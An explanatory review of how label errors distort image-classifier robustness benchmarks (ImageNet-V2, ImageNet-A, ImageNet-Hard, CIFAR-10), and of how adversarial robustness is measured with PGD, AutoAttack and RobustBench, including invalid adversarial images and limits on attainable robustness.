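Researchers usually measure robustness to distribution shift by comparing a network's accuracy on the original test set with its accuracy on a test set containing a different kind of image. Both sets contain wrong labels. If one set has more wrong labels than the other, the two accuracies can differ even when the network handles both kinds of image equally well.

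### Three ways to build the second test set

The easiest way to build such a test is to alter photographs that people have already labelled. ImageNet-C, the collection of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded validation photographs, takes all its labels from the originals. Volkov and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind keep the original label errors. A tiger wrongly labelled "tiger cat" appears in ImageNet-C with that label 75 times, once for each of 15 corruptions at five levels.

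Because both sets have the same share e of wrong labels, the effect on the measured drop is limited. Let a and a′ be the network's accuracy on the correctly labelled images before and after corruption, and let r and r′ be the shares of wrong labels it reproduces. Then

measured drop = (1 − e)(a − a′) + e(r − r′)

Suppose 12% of the labels are wrong and corrupting the images lowers accuracy on the correctly labelled ones from 90% to 60%. If the network never reproduces a wrong label, the measured drop is 26.4 points instead of 30. If it reproduces a third of the wrong labels on the clean images and none on the corrupted ones, the measured drop is 30.4 points.

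A second way is to collect new photographs by the original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet-V2. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidate photographs from Flickr and asked them to select every photograph of a named class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original validation photographs, so the researchers could choose ten new photographs per class whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. They then checked the collection and removed mislabelled images.

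The third way is to use a failure screen, a rule that builds a hard benchmark by keeping the images that chosen networks get wrong. ImageNet-A began with web images for 200 of the ImageNet classes. Its screen kept those that ResNet-50 networks misclassified in all ten crops, which are pieces cut from the image. People then picked out the clear pictures of single objects, leaving 7,500. ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images from seven ImageNet-style collections. Its screen used CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images to text, and kept an image only if CLIP failed on all 324 crops, taken at 36 scales and nine positions.

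### Accuracy above or below the line

A network that does well on ImageNet usually does well on a shifted test set too, so its accuracy on the shifted set partly reflects how good it is in general. On ImageNet-V2 the relationship is close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues fitted

accuracy on ImageNet-V2 = 1.11 · (accuracy on ImageNet) − 20.2%

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy such a line predicts. A network that scores 80% on ImageNet should score about 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. If it scores 72% instead, it has lost eight points, but its effective robustness is +3.4 points because ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy lose more.

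Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Each photograph has a difficulty and each network a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

α = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

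Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies on two test sets makes both linear functions of s, and therefore of each other. The researchers present this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation. But it shows that slightly harder photographs can lower every network's accuracy without changing how the networks rank.

Effective robustness is useful for testing whether a special training method helps. On their new photographs for CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues tested a standard network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Its result was almost exactly on the line of the other networks, so its effective robustness to this shift was about zero.

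### A nine-point drop without any loss of robustness

Suppose a network correctly identifies 90% of the photographs in both the original and the new test set, with the same rate for correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs, and its answer never matches a wrong label. If 5% of the original labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If 15% of the new labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. Someone who compares the two scores may conclude from the nine-point drop that the network is worse at recognising the new photographs, although it recognises both sets equally well.

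Effective robustness removes this false drop if every network loses accuracy to the wrong labels in the same proportion, because the fitted line moves down with the scores. It fails when some networks reproduce more wrong labels than others. Imagine a group of ordinary networks that are also equally accurate on both sets but reproduce a third of the wrong labels. With the same 5% and 15% of wrong labels, their scores lie on the line

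new accuracy = 0.895 · (original accuracy) + 3.5%

This line predicts that the network that never copies will score 80.0% on the new set. The network scores 76.5%, so its effective robustness is −3.5 points. This negative value doesn't indicate a weakness, because the network differs from the others only in that it doesn't repeat mistakes in the labels. Researchers usually fit the line to networks trained on ImageNet's labels, and the relabelling of ImageNet showed that these networks do repeat such mistakes.

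### The dispute over ImageNet-V2

The accuracy drop of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2 was surprising because Recht and colleagues had closely copied the original procedure. Each additional point of accuracy on the old validation set came with 1.11 points on the new set. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old photographs, since the newest and most accurate networks should then have gained least on the new ones.

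The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and two other versions of ImageNet-V2, drawn from the same pool of candidates, supported this. When they matched the selection frequencies of the original photographs, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on ImageNet. When they accepted only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, the difference shrank to 3.2 points. With the ten most frequently selected photographs per class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on ImageNet. Changing how many workers must select a photograph could therefore change the result by about 14 points.

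The main version was harder even though it matched the original selection frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attribute this to the small number of votes per photograph. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups will have identical records, but the selected fair coins will still land heads only half of the time in later flips.

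Flickr's search results contain many photographs that show the named class poorly or not at all, whereas ImageNet's photographs have already passed a selection. If seven of ten workers select a photograph from each source, the Flickr photograph is more likely to be a poor example that got too many votes by chance, and the ImageNet photograph a good one that got too few. Matching photographs by their votes therefore tends to pair a harder Flickr image with an easier ImageNet image.

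In a simple model of this process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched photographs follows the intended distribution, and the rest resemble unfiltered candidates. Here n is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies among the candidates. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the values Engstrom and colleagues use for illustration, 29% of the photographs resemble unfiltered candidates, compared with 9% with 40 workers.

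Engstrom and colleagues then collected new votes from 40 workers per photograph. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-V2. The new averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, with ImageNet now higher. Both averages probably rose because workers were screened more strictly, so Engstrom and colleagues also reanalyzed the original votes. When they repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes per photograph, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes causes the drop.

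To estimate how much of the drop remains without this bias, they reweighted the photographs in ImageNet-V2 so that their selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Using the 40 votes without correction reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Some of the same bias remained, because 40 votes are also a noisy measurement. A standard statistical correction lowered the drop to 4.6 points, and a model of the true selection frequencies lowered it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The last figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but under all three methods, the choice of photographs accounts for at least half of the original drop.

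ImageNet-V2 does not seem to have more wrong labels than the original ImageNet, so label errors don't seem to explain its extra difficulty. They were a plausible explanation because workers select a photograph less often if its label is wrong. In the human relabelling of ImageNet-V2 that Guo uses, 11.9% of the labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% in an older relabelling of ImageNet made by a similar procedure. The comparison is rough because different people did the work and the newer effort added a round of corrections. The makers of ImageNet-V2 had removed the incorrect images they noticed, which may have kept the number of wrong labels down.

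A later explanation is that some labels are right but incomplete. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 networks and found that accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet when only the recorded label counted. When any valid label counted, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. About 48% of the ImageNet-V2 photographs had several valid labels, compared with 16% of the ImageNet photographs, so counting only the recorded label had marked more valid answers wrong on ImageNet-V2.

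However, these two percentages come from different labelling efforts. If the people who labelled ImageNet-V2 accepted additional classes more readily, the new rule would favour that set and artificially shrink the drop. This probably happened to some extent. An earlier study labelled 1,000 photographs from each set and found several valid labels in 30.0% of the ImageNet sample and 34.4% of the ImageNet-V2 sample, a much smaller difference. ReImageNet's figure for ImageNet is a third, also about twice the 16%. Anzaku and colleagues themselves found that a difference remained among photographs with the same number of labels.

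*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, the earlier study by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, also provides the best evidence that part of the drop is real. Five people trained on the ImageNet classes did equally well on both sets, while every network did worse on ImageNet-V2. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4 points above the best network's on ImageNet and 10 points above it on ImageNet-V2. Wrong labels or rejected valid answers should have lowered the human scores too. The effects of the different explanations can't simply be added up, because a photograph with several objects may also receive fewer votes for any one of them. Together, the explanations leave a real loss of a few points, much smaller than the 11 to 14 points originally reported.

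### Failure screens collect wrong labels

A failure screen keeps an image when a network's answer differs from the label. This happens when the network is wrong, but also when the network is right and the label is wrong. Adding more networks doesn't help tell these cases apart, because if a photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", the answer of every network that recognises the bridge will differ from the label.

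Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation set, using ReImageNet's corrected labels. The study covers 103 classifiers: 67 trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 that match images to text without training on those labels, and 14 trained on other images, up to billions of them, and then adapted to ImageNet. The main screen looked for images that every classifier in the first group misclassified. It used 66 of the 67, because one was not ready in time, and found 1,892 such images. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a definite judgement on 1,833 of them, and 61% of those 1,833 had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

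A short identity links these percentages. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that pass the screen, and c the share of mislabelled images that pass it. With N images in total, π·c·N mislabelled images pass, out of f·N images that pass altogether. The share of wrong labels among the images that pass is therefore

θ = π · c / f

The following counts use only images with a definite judgement. The two entries marked "about" follow from the rounded figure of 61%.

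| | Correct label | Wrong label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 43,502 | 5,410 | 48,912 |
| Images that all 66 networks miss | about 713 | about 1,120 | 1,833 |
| Share that passes the screen | 1.6% | 20.7% | 3.75% |

The identity gives 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375 = 0.61, so wrong labels rise from about 11% of the images before screening to about 61% of those that pass. The screen removes almost four fifths of the mislabelled images but more than 98% of the correctly labelled ones, which makes a mislabelled image about 13 times as likely to pass as a correctly labelled one.

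Another 26% of the 1,833 images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a network may have named a different one. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 networks could name, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

Stricter screens produce a larger share of wrong labels. A single ResNet-50 misses 23.5% of the images in the set, and 27.6% of those have a wrong label. Each time adding networks to the screen halves the number of images that pass, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.34. Going from one ResNet-50 to all 66 networks takes about 2.65 halvings, and 27.6% × 1.34^2.65 is about 60%, close to the measured 61%. This agreement is not an independent test, because Guo fitted the factor to these same networks. But the fitted curve also predicted the results for screens made from the other two families of classifiers,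 with an average error of 2.4 percentage points.

The curve is less accurate on other images. The same 66 networks all missed the labels of 726 photographs in ImageNet-V2. The curve predicted that 46% of these labels would be wrong, but 67% were wrong according to the human relabelling. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 1% of the labels differ from most people's answer, yet about half of the images that passed the strictest screens were mislabelled. The best networks make so few mistakes on CIFAR-10 that hardly any correctly labelled images pass.

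The 61% should be treated with caution. ReImageNet's annotators would have marked some correct labels as wrong if the suggestions they were shown led them to overlook the object named in the original label. The older relabelling, in which people also judged classes proposed by networks, gives a higher figure of 69%. AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction, and the code and data are not yet public, so other researchers can't rerun the analysis. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because it follows from the identity whenever networks miss mislabelled images more often than correctly labelled ones.

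Northcutt and colleagues used nearly the same kind of rule for the opposite purpose, to find and correct label errors. Guo ranked the validation images by the 66 networks' average confidence in the recorded label and took the same number of lowest-ranked images as had passed the strict screen; 58% of them were mislabelled. Building a hard test by keeping every image that all networks miss is therefore also a fairly good way to collect label errors.

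More accurate networks have a larger share of wrong labels among the images they miss. The share is 18% for AlexNet and 42% for the most accurate of the 66 networks. Someone who builds a test by selecting images that today's models miss therefore starts with a larger share of wrong labels than the makers of ImageNet-A did.

Some of the images that many networks misclassify are correctly labelled but difficult, and relabelling can separate them from the labelling errors. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks missed and kept only the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of a single object. The 36 classifiers not used to select the images averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 and 44% on the confirmed images, far below their 79% on the whole validation set.

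### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-Hard's creators removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo matched 5,646 images to their originals and looked up the corrected labels. For 32% of the 5,464 images with a definite judgement, none of the answers that the benchmark accepts was correct.

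No relabelling existed for the benchmark's other sources, such as sketches. One volunteer reviewed 200 of these images without seeing any network's answers, and judged the label wrong in 41% of the 143 they could decide on. The rate was highest, at 66%, for images from ObjectNet. ObjectNet's labels record what the photographer placed in front of the camera, so some may be right even though nobody could recognise the object in the picture.

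In ImageNet-A, by contrast, Guo did not find a measurably higher share of wrong labels than in ImageNet. The same volunteer judged 200 ImageNet-A images, could decide on 140, and found wrong labels in 10% of those (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), compared with 11.1% in ImageNet. The test could have missed a moderate increase, because the 140 images include only about 14 errors and the volunteer had accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels among test images with known labels. Depending on how many of the 60 undecided images are mislabelled, the true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

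Two differences in construction could explain why ImageNet-A fared better. Guo repeated ImageNet-A's screen on the validation images of its 200 classes, using a ResNet-50 that could choose only among those classes. Of the images that passed, 24% had a wrong label, although the curve predicted 60%. The limited choice makes the screen look stricter than it is. The network can no longer confuse an object with any of the other 800 classes, so fewer images pass, but correctly and wrongly labelled images drop out at about the same rate.

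After the screen, people also chose clear images for ImageNet-A, a step that the repetition left out. AdVQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures, suggests that such a check can matter. It includes only questions that fooled a model and for which people agreed that the picture contained the answer. People disagreed strongly about the answer to 10.5% of its questions, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary benchmark of this kind. The two benchmarks also differ in their pictures and in how their questions were written, so the check may not be the only cause.

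### What corrected labels change

How much correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels changes accuracy depends on the scoring rule. On the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, the best of the 103 models scores 62.5% with the original labels. Its score rises to 70.5% if the benchmark also accepts every class that ReImageNet's annotators found, but this rule still gives credit for answers that match wrong original labels. A stricter rule accepts only classes that are present in the image and leaves out images that contain none. On the remaining images, the same model's score rises only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it loses credit for answers that matched wrong labels almost as often as it gains credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong.

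The order of the models hardly changes. Under the strict rule, the top ten models move by at most two places. Guo measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 0.93, so about 96% of the pairs keep their order.

Effective robustness is less stable. Guo applied a standard transformation to the accuracies, fitted a line to the 67 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, and compared the 22 models that match images to text with that line. On ImageNet-Hard, these 22 models were on average 3.7 points below the line with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with corrected answers for the whole benchmark. The correction therefore reverses the apparent effect of training on images and text, from making networks less robust to this kind of image to making them more robust. Kendall's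 tau between the two orderings by effective robustness was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs of models changed order.

The reversal depends on labels that no person assigned. For the half of the benchmark that doesn't come from ImageNet, two multimodal language models judged the images, and a corrected answer counted if both named it. They chose from a short list that three classifiers had helped to propose. One of these classifiers matches images to text, which may have favoured other models of that kind. Leaving out the three classifiers made little difference to the average, which still went from −3.9 to +1.9, but it doesn't remove their influence on the short list.

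On the half that people corrected, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative. Corrections therefore helped the image-and-text models on both halves, though the evidence that they raise the average is much better than the evidence that they turn it from negative to positive.

The comparison may overstate the effective robustness of image-and-text models in one way and understate it in another. Guo corrected only the ImageNet-Hard scores and kept the original labels for ImageNet accuracy, which determines what the line predicts. Image-and-text models gain more than the others when ImageNet's own labels are corrected, so correcting both axes would raise the accuracy expected of them and probably lower their effective robustness again. But ImageNet-Hard's makers chose its images based on the failures of CLIP, which is an image-and-text model. CLIP ranks last of 103 models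 under the original labels and 98th under the corrected labels for the whole benchmark. Other image-and-text models may share many of its mistakes, and correcting labels cannot remove that disadvantage.

### How firm are ReImageNet's lower bounds?

Most benchmarks derived from ImageNet have never been fully relabelled. Volkov and colleagues tried to estimate the number of wrong labels in six of them without relabelling them. They used two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and looked only at images on which both agreed. On ImageNet, they measured how often the shared answer was wrong according to the new labels. On each derived benchmark, they measured how often it differed from the recorded label. They then subtracted the first rate from the second and multiplied the difference by the number of images on which the models agreed. They argue that the result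 is a lower bound on the number of wrong labels.

| Benchmark | Images with a shared answer | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Shared answer conflicts with benchmark label | Claimed minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 6,801 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 (4.4% of the benchmark) |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 (1.5%) |
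| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 33,120 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 (5.6%) |

A conflict can arise because the label is wrong or because both models make the same mistake. Counting the conflicts caused by wrong labels therefore requires subtracting the shared mistakes on the derived benchmark. Volkov and colleagues instead subtract the rate of shared mistakes on ImageNet, and state that they assume the models behave consistently on both datasets.

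If the models err together more often on the new images than assumed, the bound is too high. For ImageNet-A, each additional percentage point of shared mistakes lowers the claimed minimum of 433 images by about 35. At a rate of 8% instead of 2.57%, the minimum would be 241, and at 14.8% it would be zero. The assumption is especially doubtful for ImageNet-A because its makers selected images that networks get wrong. It is also doubtful for the other benchmarks, since drawings and new photographs are harder for networks than ImageNet's own validation images.

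The two rates also follow different scoring rules. On ImageNet, a shared answer counts as right if it names any object that the annotators found. On ImageNet-V2, it must match the photograph's one recorded label. If both models answer "wall clock" for a photograph labeled "barbershop", the method counts a conflict, even though the label and the answer are both correct. This raises the second rate but not the first, and would inflate the bound even if the models made no more mistakes than before.

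The calculation alone doesn't guarantee the claimed minimums, but they may still be true, since human judgements support them. People who relabelled ImageNet-V2 marked 11.9% of its labels as wrong, well above the claimed 4.4%. The volunteer's estimate for ImageNet-A is 10%, which is above the claimed 5.8%, although its confidence interval extends slightly below 5.8%.

The table does not support Volkov and colleagues' other conclusion, that errors reach the derived benchmarks at 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet rate. The upper figure is 14.80% divided by 2.57%, but 2.57% is how often two models share a wrong answer on ImageNet, not the share of its labels that are wrong. By their own count, about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, more than twice the highest minimum error rate for any of the six derived benchmarks.

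## Adversarial tests and images whose true class has changed

People had to label the new photographs in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. An adversarial test instead makes slight changes to images that already have labels and keeps those labels. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10 and limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255. The resulting score can overstate the network's robustness if the tester misses a perturbation that would make the network err. It can also understate robustness if a perturbation changes what people see in the image, because an answer counted as wrong may then be right.

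### Searching for a damaging perturbation

Calculating robust accuracy exactly requires knowing the network's answer under every allowed perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may rise or fall by up to eight whole steps, a single image has about 10^3,780 altered versions. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is computationally hard even for networks with one layer. Testers therefore search each image for a perturbation that causes an error and count the images for which they find none.

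The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on a number called the loss, written L(x + δ, y), which is small when the network gives the label y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of how quickly the loss would change if each of the 3,072 numbers increased slightly. The program starts from a small random perturbation and repeats one step:

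δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so each number in the image moves by the same amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The function proj then moves any number that has left the allowed range back to the edge. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use steps of 2/255, with ten steps on each image during training and 40 in some of their tests. If a pixel value was originally 120 and the search has raised it to 127, another upward step would take it to 129. That is nine above the original, and the limit is eight, so the projection sets it to 128.

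One successful perturbation proves that a network is not robustly correct on an image, but a failed search may have missed a perturbation that works. The share of images for which no search has succeeded is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and further searches cannot raise it. If a search finds no successful perturbation for 6,500 of 10,000 images, the tester reports 65%. If a later search succeeds on 500 of those 6,500, the figure falls to 60%.

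### Defences that failed under better tests

PGD works only if the gradient points in a useful direction. If a program rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives it, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the network's output, so the gradient is zero and the search does not move from its starting point. The network may still be vulnerable, because a change of eight steps can move a pixel to the next level. Randomness inside the network causes a related problem, since the gradient differs from one run to the next. According to Croce and colleagues, defences of this sort often make the search harder without adding much robustness.

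Between 2018 and 2020, many published defences looked robust until other researchers tested them with better attacks. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 listed two defences that had been presented at major conferences, one in 2020 with a robust accuracy of 0.26% and one in 2019 with 0.28%. An ordinary undefended network had 0.00%.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows that an upper bound on robust accuracy can be far above the true value. The standard test measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that a search using only the network's outputs had found many failures that the gradient searches had missed, lowering the score by more than ten points. This was suspicious because a search with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it. When they ran the output-only search 30 times instead of once, with different random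 choices, the measured robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images made during training, has held up much better. A network that Madry and colleagues trained this way in 2018 still scored 44.04% on the same leaderboard. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) count the method and its variants among the few still unbroken defences that have no mathematical guarantee.

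### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defence have little reason to search hard for its failures, and they can also weaken the search by accident if they choose a poor step size. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four searches that needs no tuning. Each search runs only on the images for which the earlier ones found no adversarial example.

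The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second is the same program with a different loss, based on the ratio

(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the network's score for the labelled class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 10 for the labelled class and 6 and 2 for the next two, the ratio is (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A network that multiplied all its scores by 100 would give the same answers, but its ordinary loss would be so close to zero that the gradient could vanish in the computer's arithmetic. The ratio would still be 0.5. The third search looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs.

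RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every network it lists, and its maintainers repeat the evaluation themselves. They exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard test is reliable for these. If anyone finds more failures than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy. Croce and colleagues accept that their rules may bias the leaderboard against some defences that work. They chose to measure fewer networks reliably, which seems right given how the earlier defences fared.

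The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 with a very large network and 500 million training samples, nearly all of them computer-generated. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75.28% by modifying that network after training. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% for a network of a different design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 robust networks that RobustBench listed for this task. The newest dated from 2024, and the highest score was still 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' unmodified network first, perhaps because it used an older copy of the leaderboard.

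The last 1.57 points of the record are less certain than the rest. Amini and colleagues added an operation throughout the network that replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit and hardly changes accuracy on unaltered images. But no gradient passes through a replaced value, and blocked gradients have misled testers before. AutoAttack's last search doesn't need gradients, which offers some protection. An attack designed for this operation would better test whether the whole gain is real.

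Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found published accuracies for ordinary networks of exactly the same design in 41 of the 98 cases, and the robust versions were on average 7.9 points less accurate. The record holder gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, while the best ordinary network gets 99.5%. On ImageNet the average gap is 8.5 points, though wrong labels in the test set may exaggerate it.

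### Images that no longer fit their labels

Every adversarial test described so far assumes that no perturbation within the limit changes an image's true class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether this holds at a limit of 8/255.

Their suspicion came from an attempt to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (the numerical settings that a network learns) on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

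loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants chosen to match the results. This version is for generated images of perfect quality, and the full formula has adjustments for worse ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fit gave E = 0.48. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy on perturbed images, and yields 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. Even an unlimited budget would therefore leave a tenth of the images misclassified. By their estimate, reaching human performance would take some 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 advanced chips.

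The predicted ceiling is a long extrapolation from networks that reach about 74%. It also depends on the formula. Another fitted formula gave E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%.

To find out why some images might be impossible to classify correctly, the researchers took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three people and GPT-4, a multimodal language model, classified the altered images and marked their confidence as high or low. The people then classified the originals. An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave its recorded label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid adversarial images, which people no longer see as showing the labelled class. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), the network and most of the people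 gave the same answer, which differed from the recorded label. The others had become too unclear to recognise.

The people named the recorded class for about 64% of the 2,629 altered images on average. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% over the whole test set. This is close to the ceiling their formula predicted. They then removed the invalid images and recalculated the network's score:

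7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

The network's score thus rises by almost six points, but the estimated human accuracy also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the difference between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid images can explain why nobody scores 100% on this test, but not why the network does worse than people.

Part of the missing 10% is due to the original images rather than the attack. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. Depending on whether this means percentage points or a proportion, they must have misclassified roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 originals, which is between 30% and 40% of the number they misclassified after the attack. The network also misclassified about 630 test images before they were altered. An image in the invalid group may therefore have been blurry, ambiguous or mislabelled from the start.

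The study is small, and its three raters belonged to the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew the images were designed to fool a network. The assumption about the other 7,371 images can only raise the estimate of human accuracy. If people had misclassified 2% of those images, the estimate would be 89.0%. The perturbations were also designed to fool the network rather than people, so 90.46% isn't a measure of human robust accuracy. Perturbations optimised against a person would presumably lower human accuracy further. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into a public online quiz so that others could add to their estimate.

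Bartoldson and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who fooled people with small perturbations of high-resolution ImageNet photographs, and did so more easily when they designed the perturbations against a robust network. A robust network seems to respond to some of the same features as people, so changes that fool it are more likely to fool people. Invalid images could therefore become more common as networks improve. Deleting a fixed list of 727 images would not solve the problem, because an attack on a different network would produce different altered images.

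### Networks that are too stable

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the answer should change. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the class people saw, but networks built for robustness kept their old answers. For some of these networks, a mathematical proof guaranteed that the answer would not change.

The usual formula for robust accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches the original label, even when the perturbation has changed the image's true class. If an allowed perturbation makes a horse look like a dog to everyone, the formula still counts "horse" as correct and "dog" as an error.

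Let v be the share of test images whose true class some allowed perturbation can change. A network that classifies every altered image correctly must change its answer on each of these, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − v. If only the roughly 280 images that misled most people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study count towards v, the limit is about 97%. If all 727 invalid images count, it is about 93%. The real limit could be lower, because the study examined only images on which one network failed.

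The record of 75% is far below these limits, so current scores do not show whether networks are too stable. Scoring on individual images can still favor the wrong network. On the 280 images, Bartoldson and colleagues' network was marked wrong for agreeing with most of the people. A network that ignored the perturbation and gave the original label would have scored up to 2.8 percentage points higher.

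Removing invalid images corrects only part of the problem, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for them among the network's failures. If a perturbation can change the true class of some of the 7,371 images counted as successes, the test still counts the network's unchanged answer as correct. To find such cases, a tester would have to look for perturbations that change people's answers but not the network's, and then show the perturbed images to people. PGD can't do this, since it uses the network's loss to choose perturbations and counts an image as a failure only when the network's answer changes.

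Adversarial training may teach networks to be too stable. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that their ten-step training attack altered until it could pass for a dog. During training, the network receives such a picture with the label "horse", so the training procedure has introduced a label error into a correctly labelled image. The researchers give only preliminary evidence of this and don't estimate how often it happens.

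### The highest attainable robustness

Zhang and Evans approached the question of a limit from the people's labels rather than from the networks. They use the stricter definition of robustness, based on the true class of each altered image, so a network gains nothing by being too stable. Any real network makes some errors on unaltered images. Every image within 8/255 of one of these errors is vulnerable, because an attacker can turn it into the misclassified one. The limit on robustness therefore depends on how few images can lie near the errors:

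highest attainable robustness = 1 − min μ(E_ε)

Here E is a set of images that the network misclassifies, E_ε is E plus every image within the allowed distance ε of it, and μ is the share of all images that fall in a set. The minimum is over all sets E that contain at least a given share of images, such as 8%.

Earlier researchers had computed this limit without using labels, which allows the errors to lie anywhere. Zhang and Evans show what is wrong with that for two classes that form bell-shaped clusters. The errors then do least damage if they all lie far from the boundary between the classes, where every image is easy. No sensible training method would produce a network that misclassifies only the easiest images. Real errors tend to fall on images that people find ambiguous, so Zhang and Evans restricted E to sets with enough label uncertainty, which they define for one image as

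u(x) = 1 − p(y) + max p(c)

where p(y) is the share of people who chose the recorded label y and max p(c) is the largest share for any other class. If everyone agrees with the label, u is 0. If everyone agrees on a different class, u is 2. For a blurry picture labelled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 40% a dog, u is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Zhang and Evans took the share of people who chose each label from CIFAR-10H, for which Peterson and colleagues collected about 51 answers per image. More than 80% of the test images had an uncertainty below 0.1, but the images that leading robust networks misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23. For networks that misclassify at least 8% of unaltered images, Zhang and Evans first estimated the highest attainable robustness at about 90%. The estimate fell to about 82% when they required the misclassified images to have an average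 uncertainty of at least 0.17. The best network at the time had reached 66%.

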